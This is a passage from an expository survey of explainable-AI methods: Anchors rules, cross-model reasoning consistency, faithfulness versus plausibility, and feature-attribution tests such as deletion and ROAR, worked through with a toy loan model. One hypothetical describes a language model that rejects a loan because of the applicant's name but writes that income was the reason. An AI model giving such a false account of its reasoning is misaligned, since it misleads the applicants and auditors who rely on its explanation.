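For a rejected loan applicant, suppose that 28 of the 70 applicants without an extra missed payment also have i below −1. The empty rule has a precision of 12%, the overall rejection rate. A rule with only the missed payment has a precision of 40%, and one with only low income has a precision of 30%, because the model rejects 12 of the 40 low earners. Neither is precise enough, so the search combines the two conditions, which gives a precision of 100% and a coverage of 12%.

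The search always finds a rule, since one that lists every feature of the case is perfectly precise. Its main weakness is that the rule has to be long near a decision boundary, where almost any change to the case alters the output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a person a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age range and type of job. They concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases, although users may still apply LIME's explanations too widely.

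According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default version of Anchors for text looks for the shortest anchor instead of maximising coverage directly, because shorter anchors tend to cover more cases. But a rule based on one rare word can cover fewer cases than a rule based on two common words.

The measured precision also depends on the variations used. For images, the method pastes another picture over everything outside the anchor, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is quite unrealistic, so a precision of 95% on such images does not guarantee 95% on ordinary photographs. For tables, they checked the rules on real cases the method had not used, and average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7% across three datasets and three types of model.

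High coverage can also reveal a fault. A system for answering questions about pictures was asked which animal a picture showed, and it correctly answered "dog". The anchor was only the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture showed, so it was barely using the rest of the question.

### Coverage against precision in practice

Raising coverage often lowers precision. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared anchors with a new rule-finding method on models that combine many decision trees. On the most complex type, the new method's rules had higher coverage on every dataset where it could run, but their precision was mostly between 80% and 90%, while the anchors all exceeded 95%. Part of the extra coverage may have come from accepting more exceptions, so a fair comparison would hold precision equal.

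When Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME and anchors, neither consistently covered more cases. Anchors covered more in the lending data but fewer in the income data. LIME could match the precision of anchors only with cut-offs that the researchers tuned on the test answers, which a real user wouldn't have.

They also asked 26 students to predict what models would do in new cases, answering only when very confident. The table gives the results after one explanation:

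| Task | Correct when they answered: LIME | Anchors | Share of cases answered: LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Re-arrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Questions about picture 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Questions about picture 2 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Anchors mainly helped people recognize when not to answer. On the income task, students with LIME answered correctly in about 61% of all cases, compared with 43% with anchors, but they were also confidently wrong in about 28%. Students also worked faster with anchors on every task, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

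The advantage was less consistent than Ribeiro and colleagues suggest in their summary. On the re-arrest task, students with LIME were as accurate as those with anchors and answered more than twice as many cases. After a second explanation, students with anchors were much more accurate on that task (95.8% to 72.9%) but slightly less accurate on the income task (87.4% to 89.9%). With so few participants, some of this variation is probably due to chance.

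### Explaining groups of cases

Several narrow rules can together cover a large part of a model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues build a set of anchors by repeatedly adding the one that covers the most cases not yet covered. This avoids showing the user several rules about the same cases. For one model that predicted re-arrests, a randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, but 10 anchors selected this way covered about half.

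For the 100 loan applicants, three rules are enough:

- If i is above −1, the model approves the application (60 applicants).
- If i is below −1 and m = 0, the model refers it (28 applicants).
- If i is below −1 and m = 1, the model rejects it (12 applicants).

These rules describe every decision in the group, but not the whole model. An applicant with i = −0.5 and two extra missed payments would score 1 for approve and 2 for reject, so the first rule would wrongly predict approval. Nobody in the group had two extra missed payments, so the rule could have perfect precision there despite this error. A bank that starts accepting applications from a different population should therefore measure coverage and precision again.

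A common alternative is to average attributions over a group, but this can hide opposite effects. In the contrast between reject and approve, income contributes +4 for an applicant with i = −2 and −4 for one with i = 2. The average is 0, which might suggest that income doesn't matter. Rules describe the two applicants separately. They can also show how a model treats particular groups of people. One anchor for re-arrest predictions included being male, black and unmarried, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

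### Whether one model's reasoning works for others

For language models that write out their reasoning, another way to test generality is to check whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tried this with five models, the largest about 20 times the size of the smallest. They took the reasoning one model had written about a problem, inserted it where another model would normally write its own, and recorded the second model's answer. They also built combined reasoning by having two models propose short sentences and a third repeatedly choose the one it predicted best.

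They measure consistency, which is how often pairs of models give the same answer. On 100 problems that involved calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, consistency rose from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66% with shared reasoning. On tasks where models had to infer an instruction from five examples, it rose from 54% to 62%.

The second model might copy the answer, so Pal and colleagues used another language model to delete any sentence that stated it. This helps, but reasoning about a calculation may still contain the formula and all the numbers, leaving the second model with only the final arithmetic to do.

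Consistency increased much more than accuracy. On the medical problems, average accuracy was 29% with no written reasoning and at most 40% with shared reasoning. Models often agreed on the same wrong answer. Bad reasoning could also mislead a better model. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the problems correctly without reasoning, but only 24% when given the smallest model's reasoning.

Training also affected agreement more than accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on medical problems by rewarding correct answers. Agreement among other models given its reasoning then rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy hardly changed (30% before, 29% after).

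In one study, 15 computer science and healthcare researchers tended to rate reasoning higher when it produced more consistency. The study compared only four sources of reasoning, too few to establish a general relationship. The participants also judged how clear the reasoning was without having to use it, because the problems required medical expertise that many lacked.

None of these results show that the reasoning is true of the model that wrote it, and Pal and colleagues distinguish consistency from faithfulness. Suppose a language model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's name, but writes that the income is too low. Other models reading this may well reject the application too, so a false explanation would score highly. If the first model had cited the name, the others might have refused to follow its reasoning, and a true explanation would have scored badly. Models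 can also agree because they share a bias.

GPT-OSS-20B did about as well on the medical problems with its own written reasoning (43%) as without it (45%), so the accuracy figures provide no evidence that it needed the reasoning to reach its answers. That reasoning could still help other models. For a student learning to calculate a clinical value, reasoning that reliably leads to the right answer may be enough, whichever process GPT-OSS-20B used. An auditor needs evidence about GPT-OSS-20B itself, such as whether its explanation correctly predicts its answers to other questions and how varied those questions are (simulation generality).

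## Truthfulness: true to what, and how much may be left out

Before judging whether an explanation is true, an auditor has to decide what it should be true of. It could match the model's outputs, the computation that produced them, or facts about the world. An explanation that matches none of these can still convince people.

### Four tests that come apart

Chest X-rays provide a realistic example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from three institutions to test how well neural networks detect pneumonia at hospitals outside their training data. According to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, the study showed that the hospital an image came from can strongly distort what a model learns.

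Suppose a model relies entirely on a label that each hospital prints in the corner of its images. Hospital A treats many people with pneumonia, so the model outputs "pneumonia" whenever an image has A's label. A patient might receive any of these four explanations, each of which passes only one test:

| Explanation of the output "pneumonia" | Matches the outputs | Matches the computation | Gives a real medical reason | Convinces the patient |
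|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image is 1,024 pixels wide | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model used the corner of the image | No | Yes | No | No |
| You have trouble swallowing | No | No | Yes | No |
| There is a pale patch in your chest | No | No | No | Yes |

The width matches the outputs because all of hospital A's images happen to be 1,024 pixels wide and no other hospital's are. The explanation about the corner is true of the computation but doesn't help predict anything, since every image has a corner. Trouble swallowing can cause pneumonia by letting food into the lungs, though a patient may not see the connection. The pale patch is the patient's heart.

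The best explanation is that the model outputs "pneumonia" whenever it detects hospital A's label. This explanation matches both the model's outputs and its computation. It is also useful, because a doctor who believed it would stop trusting the diagnosis.

An explanation can be true to a model's outputs or to its computation, and the first is much easier to achieve. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses models that predict whether someone will be re-arrested. Most use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race, a rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions without describing how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores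 and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake, because COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

The loan model can illustrate the same mistake. Of the 100 applicants in the previous section, 40 had incomes more than 10,000 euros below average. Suppose those 40 all live in one district and the other 60 live elsewhere. A set of rules that used district instead of income would match all 100 decisions. But the model has no information about addresses, so a rejected applicant who moved to another district would still be rejected.

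The phrase "the computation" is ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many tests of truthfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. But subtracting m from all three of the loan model's formulas, as we did earlier, changes the calculation without changing any decision. Whether the reasoning has changed depends on the level of detail at which we describe it, so anyone who claims that an explanation matches the computation should specify that level.

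### One word, several meanings

Inconsistent terminology makes these distinctions harder to track. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" for accuracy about the model's reasoning, and list other researchers' names for it, including "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy" and "accountability". Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, uses "faithfulness" the same way and reserves "truthfulness" for agreement with external facts or with a source text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) quotes another survey in which "faithfulness" concerns whether a language model's output reflects what the user wrote. Molnar's balcony example, discussed earlier, ties truthfulness to generality.

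Herrera's definition of faithfulness is also unusually demanding. It requires an explanation to avoid simplification, which almost no explanation short enough to read would do.

### Plausible explanations that are false

An explanation can help people and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to the model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

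Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood a model well enough to judge would not need an explanation of it. This is slightly too strong, since anyone can check an explanation of the loan model against its formulas. But it is right about large neural networks, where people can only judge whether an explanation seems sensible.

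*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training image classifiers to rely on the intended evidence instead of misleading shortcuts, and found that the plausibility and truthfulness of explanations sometimes changed in different directions. Two of the methods improved plausibility more consistently than truthfulness. A third could make the classifier more robust while making its explanations less truthful.

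*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can also give a wrong answer and a faithful account of how it got there. Such an account is useful to anyone trying to find the error, even though it may look bad. A wrong answer with a persuasive explanation is more dangerous, and the paper cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

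### Why a true explanation can still be a bad one

Miller's Challenger example showed that a cause known for certain, oxygen, can be a worse explanation than one that is only likely, the faulty seals. Miller, crediting Denis Hilton, says this is because the explainer assumes the listener already knows there is oxygen in the atmosphere. Oxygen is also present at every launch, so it can't explain why this shuttle exploded when most do not.

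*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) treats explanation as part of a conversation and applies the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims to it. By these maxims, an explanation should be informative, relevant, clear and probably true. A bank that told a rejected applicant "the approve formula contains the constant 4" would meet the truth requirement but probably fail the other three.

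However, Hilton's account relies on the explainer and the listener sharing background knowledge. The developers of an X-ray model might not think to mention which part of the image it uses, since everyone assumes that it uses the lungs. If it uses the label in the image instead, that assumption is false, and their explanation leaves out the most important fact.

### Whether leaving out causes makes an explanation false

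Molnar writes in *Human-friendly Explanations* that selectiveness "seems to be more important than truthfulness". In Molnar's example, people explain a stock market crash by one or two causes although millions contributed, so a selective explanation omits part of the truth.

But an explanation can leave out causes without being false. "A software problem contributed to the crash" can be true even if something else also contributed, but it would then be false to say that only a software problem caused the crash. Molnar's example shows that people prefer incomplete explanations, not that they care little whether the stated causes are real.

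*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* also treats leaving something out as a loss of accuracy. It holds that an explanation people can understand must be reductive and therefore "only approximately correct". The loan model provides a counterexample. It never refers an applicant with one or more missed payments above average, because reject then scores at least 1 and refer at most 0. That statement is exactly true, even though it leaves out income, approval and most of the model.

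An omission does more harm in three situations. One is when the explanation is a rule, because leaving out a condition can make the rule false. "One extra missed payment, so rejected" was wrong about most of the applicants it covered because it left out the condition about income. By contrast, when an explanation is a list of causes, leaving one out doesn't affect the truth of the rest.

An omission can also lead people to infer something false. Grice's maxims require speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs, so listeners tend to assume they have heard enough. An applicant told only about the missed payment may reasonably conclude that they would have got the loan without it, when the model would have referred them. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that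 one compensates for the wrong conclusions people might draw from the other. The bank could add, for example, that the applicant's low income was the larger obstacle to approval.

The most serious omissions hide something the explainer would prefer not to admit. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) considers a bank whose program is biased by race. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a higher salary would have been enough, without disclosing that the applicant would also have been accepted at their current salary if they were white. The paper argues that a fair explanation must disclose every prejudicial factor that affected the applicant, even when another factor would explain the decision by itself.

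The biased bank's explanation counts against a rule proposed in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, that the test is "not how much is said but whether what is said holds". The rule correctly excludes invented reasons, but the bank's explanation would pass it. The paper does allow less omission as the stakes rise, and in a case like this, how much is left out matters as much as whether the rest is accurate.

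The evidence for Molnar's claim about what people prefer is mixed. Lombrozo's experiments with alien diseases support part of it, since many people chose a single cause when two were more likely. But Miller describes a study by Leddo and others in which people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a better explanation of Fred's trip to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry". They preferred a single cause when an action had failed. Neither study tested whether people would accept a cause they knew to be false.

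### A study that varied soundness and completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separated soundness from completeness in an experiment. They define soundness as the extent to which each part of an explanation is truthful about the system, and completeness as the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system.

The system recommended songs in two stages. It found the 15 users of the music site Last.fm whose listening best matched the participant's chosen artists, and selected other artists those users played. Then it used the votes of 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like. The 17 participants, aged 19 to 34 and with no background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

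Each participant received paper explanations of one of four kinds:

| Soundness | Completeness | Account of how the system chose songs | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simpler tree fitted to the system's predictions | 10 | No |
| High | Low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
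| Low | High | One tree that used a single feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes |

All the groups also saw a full list of the song features the system could use, and all but the high-soundness, low-completeness group saw how confident the system was in each prediction. The experiment varied only the explanations, although Miller's survey describes it as making the recommendations less correct.

Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding by counting each person's correct statements about the system, subtracting the incorrect ones and converting the result to a 0-to-10 scale. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness, although the researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people. Only people in that group correctly described how the system chose songs. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest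 average score. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it didn't, while those in the other groups averaged 4.3 and 6.3.

The group given highly sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores, and one participant said she was still trying to grasp the sheet that explained the song choices. People in the two high-soundness groups expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3). Those who had an overview also looked at it less often, probably because the trees took up their attention.

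Low soundness mainly reduced trust. The three lowest trust scores came from the group that saw single-feature trees, and one member couldn't understand why the explanations kept returning to loudness. People in this group correctly suspected that the explanations were inaccurate, but wrongly thought that they were also incomplete. Across all participants, ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Even so, the group with low soundness and high completeness rated the explanations as most worth the effort.

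Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so this is still a hypothesis. Of the two high-completeness groups, the one given accurate explanations understood the system better and trusted the explanations more, which suggests that soundness matters too. The experiment doesn't test Molnar's advice to give one to three reasons. Its more complete explanations contained more kinds of information about the system, and participants spent up to two hours learning how it worked, whereas someone with one question about one decision may be satisfied with much less.

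With short and long explanations alike, every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had the full list of features. People fill gaps in an explanation with guesses, and they sometimes guess even when they have the information.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues later turned these findings into three principles for explanations: be sound, be complete, but don't overwhelm. The third conflicts with the other two. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes it easier to follow but less sound, and showing only 10 of a model's 10,000 features makes the explanation less complete. To reduce this conflict, they prefer to change the model, by choosing a kind that needs little simplification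 or by training it on fewer features.

### Strict and graded standards

Rudin would go further and, for high-stakes decisions, stop explaining complex models altogether. The central argument concerns substitute models:

1. If a substitute matched the original model perfectly, it could replace it, and nobody would need the original.
2. So a substitute that is worth having as an explanation must be wrong about some cases.
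3. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.
4. So the user can't rely on the explanation, or on the model it is supposed to explain.

The 90% figure may even be misleadingly high. A substitute for the loan model could approve everyone whose income is above the cut-off, 10,000 euros below average, and refer everyone else. It would agree with the model on 88 of the 100 applicants. The 12 it gets wrong are all the applicants the model rejected, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

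Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read. She finds that such models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, as in lending or criminal justice. For example, three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers had classed attention mechanisms, which weight the parts of a neural network's input, as inherently interpretable before several studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. This is a fair warning about attention but a weak objection to a model with three short rules. A more serious limitation is that nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

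Rudin's argument also applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the model's behaviour, which counterfactual explanations don't do. The statement that the rejected applicant needed just over 10,000 euros more income for approval is exactly true, even though it can't replace the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. They say the explanation and the reasoning will therefore differ on some inputs, by the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain more than one). A researcher who looks hard enough can find a counterexample to any method. If one counterexample is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method fails, and researchers can't use the test to choose between them.

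The practical point is sound, but losing information doesn't necessarily lead to error. If an explanation has less detail than the reasoning, different cases must share it, but it can be true of all of them. "More than 10,000 euros below average and one extra missed payment" is a correct explanation for every one of the 12 rejected applicants, whatever their exact incomes. Errors are hard to avoid when a method makes a claim about everything, as a linear attribution does by giving every feature a number.

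*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by proving mathematically that no regulation can simultaneously secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible explanation error. It suggests that some proposed rules implicitly require all three.

If truthfulness comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much is enough. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring it separately for different models and tasks, or for different regions of the input. Measuring it by region partly answers Rudin, because a user who knows where an explanation is reliable can use it there. For the substitute loan model, the bank would report perfect agreement for applicants above the income cut-off, 70% agreement for those below it, and no agreement for those it rejected.

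*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of criteria must be justified by what the explanation is about, which rules govern disclosure and what purpose the disclosure serves. Its example is a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in adverse action notices, the letters that tell people why a lender turned them down.

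Philosophers of science defend approximations on more general grounds. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) points out that scientific models provide understanding even though they contain deliberate simplifications, and argues that explanations of AI can too, if they acknowledge what they simplify. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts a weaker claim, that an explanation can help someone grasp how parts of a subject are connected without being strictly true. On stricter accounts, however, such an explanation can't show them why the model gave its output, because that requires knowing how the model actually reached it, not just how it might have.

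But as Mittelstadt and colleagues warned, an approximation suits experts who know where it fails. A loan applicant usually can't find out whether it fails in their case.

A reasonable standard would be strict about whether an explanation's claims are true but allow it to leave things out. If only an approximation is available, the user should know how often it is wrong for cases like theirs. It would also help to call such approximations "summaries of predictions", as Rudin suggests, because that name doesn't imply that they describe the model's computation.

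### Whether a persuasive but less accurate explanation is ever acceptable

Some researchers are willing to give up accuracy for other benefits. Miller suggests that simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs could matter as much as likelihood, or even more, if the goal is to build trust. If users won't bother with full explanations, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce soundness before completeness.

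The advice from Kulesza and colleagues may be acceptable for a music recommender, where the worst result is usually a bad song, although even there it reduced users' trust somewhat. Miller's suggestion is harder to defend, because trust is only valuable when the system is trustworthy. A doctor who trusts the X-ray model because of a plausible story about the lungs is worse off than one who has no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

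An analogy is different, because the listener knows not to take it literally. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar would tell a grandmother that cryptocurrencies are "a bit like computer gold". This leaves out nearly everything about how they work, but it isn't presented as a technical description.

A system can also often provide the benefit of a false explanation honestly. The random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's example helped people only because they revealed whether the output was likely to be correct. If the system can estimate that likelihood, it could display its confidence instead. A bank that wants rejected applicants to feel fairly treated has no equally easy substitute for a true explanation, since an applicant who gets the wrong reason may spend a year correcting something that did not affect the decision.

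## Testing whether a feature attribution is true of the model

When researchers test an attribution for a large neural network, they usually don't know which features the model relies on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew this, we would not need to estimate it.

Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They work out what should happen if an attribution is true, then check whether it happens. For example, the output should fall when they remove the most important feature. Each test relies on an assumption, and most disputes about the tests concern whether that assumption holds.

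### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with an uninformative value, such as the average.
3. Run the model again and record how far the output has fallen.
4. Do the same for the top two features, the top three and so on, and average the falls.

If s(x) is the output for the original input and s(x∖k) is the output after replacing the k highest-ranked features, the result after L steps is

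1/(L + 1) × Σ [s(x) − s(x∖k)], summed from k = 0 to L

A higher number is better, because removing the features that a true ranking puts first should make the output fall quickly. An insertion test does the reverse: it starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a faster rise in the output means a better ranking. Both tests are valid only if the output changes because of the information removed or restored, rather than because the altered input is unlike the model's training data.

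For the rejected loan applicant (i = −2, m = 1), the result depends on which output we measure:

| Quantity measured | Original | Income set to average | Missed payments set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of rejection | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Reject score minus approve score | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Reject score minus refer score | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Income would look irrelevant in a test on the reject score alone, but not in a test on the probability, because softmax compares all three scores and an average income raises the approve score. By the formula above, a ranking that puts missed payments first gets 0.67 on the reject score, and one that puts income first gets 0.33. On the probability, the two rankings get almost equal results, 0.403 and 0.400.

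Both tests describe the model correctly. The last two rows also agree with the contrastive attributions calculated earlier. A deletion test is therefore fair only if it measures the quantity the attribution explains.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Some explanations select a set of features, called a rationale, without giving each one a number. Two common tests of a rationale R are:

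- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better, because removing the real reasons should lower the output.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R). Lower is better, because the real reasons should be enough to maintain the output.

The rationale "missed payments" for the loan rejection does well on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability of rejection by 0.56. It does badly on sufficiency, because keeping it and setting income to the average lowers the probability by 0.55. The missed payment was needed for the rejection but not enough to produce it.

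A third test, infidelity, checks the attribution numbers themselves:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a change to the input, φ·I is the fall in output that the attributions predict, and E is the average over many changes. A lower score is better. The test assumes that the effects of different features add up, but often they don't. Setting income to the average lowers the probability of rejection by 0.55, and setting missed payments to the average lowers it by 0.56, but doing both lowers it by only 0.65. If I records only which features we reset, the best possible attributions are about 0.40 and 0.41, and their predictions are wrong by about 0.15 for each of these three changes.

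The three tests can also contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with a small model that has four features and an output of 20 for the case in question. Three explanations, each with a different pair of features at the top, get these results:

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
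|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The model is an ordinary one, since adding a feature never lowers its output. According to the paper, the tests give different results because an attribution doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model. We can read it as a prediction of how the output will change, a list of features the output depends on, or a list of features that are enough to produce the output. An explanation can be right on one reading and wrong on another.

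### Inputs the model has never seen

For the loan model, the average applicant is a natural replacement, but there is no equivalent for part of a photograph. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 images and a standard image classifier, ResNet50. Changing only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as noise, a single colour or a local average, substantially changed the ranking of the methods.

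They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. If the test replaces features with zero, the best attribution is each feature's weight times its value. If it adds random noise, the best attribution is the weight alone. For example, suppose the approve score is 4 + 2i − m, and an applicant has income i = 0.5 and missed payments m = 3. Setting income to zero changes the score by 1, and setting missed payments to zero changes it by 3. Adding 1 to income changes the score by 2, and adding 1 to missed payments changes it by 1. The two tests therefore rank the features in opposite orders, even though we know everything about the model.

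Insertion tests gave more stable rankings, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike any the network had seen in training. Picard and colleagues think the best score goes to whichever method gets the image out of this unnatural state in the fewest steps. None of the usual replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image natural. When an image was made up entirely of the replacement, the network usually still recognised some object in it with confidence. Generating a replacement image from the network itself improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly reports that completely black inputs can produce high confidence, so a good insertion score need not reflect how the network processed the original picture.

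A method can also score well because it resembles the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses a method for language models that zeroes features and measures the effect on the prediction. In theory, no method can beat it on a deletion test that measures the same effect, since the two procedures are essentially the same. The paper weakens this advantage by instead counting how often the predicted class flips. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) raises a similar concern about LIME, which also works by altering the input.

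These tests often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and others in which several popular tests correlated only weakly, and recommends using several different tests and reporting where they disagree. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found conflicting rankings from deletion, insertion and two tests designed to correct for unnatural inputs. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution that outperformed leading methods on existing tests, so using several tests helps only if they don't share the same flaw.

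### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unnatural inputs with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). If the model has been trained on images with missing pixels, the gaps will no longer be strange to it. The procedure is:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top t% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
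3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The result is the new model's accuracy at each value of t. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution, assuming a model can't recover from losing the pixels that mattered.

The first finding was that retraining greatly affects accuracy. ResNet50 classified 76.68% of unaltered images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the first network was trained on, not from lost information.

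The second finding was that three standard methods did no better than random rankings on all three image collections, and usually did worse. The three were the plain gradient; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one; and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

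In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the poor results and blamed them on the test. ROAR removes pixels with the highest positive attributions first, so pixels with large negative attributions remain. These count as evidence for another class, but they can still help a retrained model recognise the right one. They can also be part of the object, because a feature can raise a class's score while lowering its probability. In the loan model, if an applicant with i = −2 goes from an average number of missed payments to one fewer, the approve score rises from 0 to 1. But the refer score rises from 2 to 4, so the probability of approval falls from 0.11 to 0.05.

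Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest. To save time, they adjust the existing model instead of training a new one, and in the fastest version they adjust only its final layer. With this method, Integrated Gradients ranked first on three small image datasets, as they had expected from theory. On a larger network called SwinT, it did about as well as random rankings.

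The small-scale result supports the new test less than it seems to. Cai and colleagues treat the success of Integrated Gradients as a sign that the test works, but a test should determine whether Integrated Gradients is the best method. The test also removes pixels by setting them to the same blank values that Integrated Gradients uses as its starting point.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem. Blurring the attribution maps improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add any information about the model. The likely reason is that a blurred map removes solid blocks, while a speckled one leaves enough pixels for the new model to fill the gaps. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 62% after they removed a random 90% of the pixels, but only 5% after they removed a single rectangle of the same area,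 although the rectangle was also chosen at random and so contained no information about the model. The effect of removing solid blocks may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

A variant called ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining. It addresses a different leak, described in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), in which the shape of the missing region can reveal what the picture showed. But blurring improved the ROAD result too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. The video paper instead regenerates the input without the content in question and compares the effect with that of deleting the same amount at random.

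Even a perfect version of ROAR would test a different model from the one we want to explain. Suppose that the low earners all live in one district, as in the earlier example, but that the bank now records the district. If we removed income and retrained, the new model could use district instead and make the same decisions. ROAR would then make income look unimportant, although the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide one another's importance in this way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds that retraining tests don't directly assess the explanation of a particular case, such as the one a rejected applicant receives.

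### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, altered the model and left the input alone. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, with the important pixels highlighted. If the map depends on what the model has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. The test compares two maps of the same image:

similarity(map from the trained weights, map from random weights)

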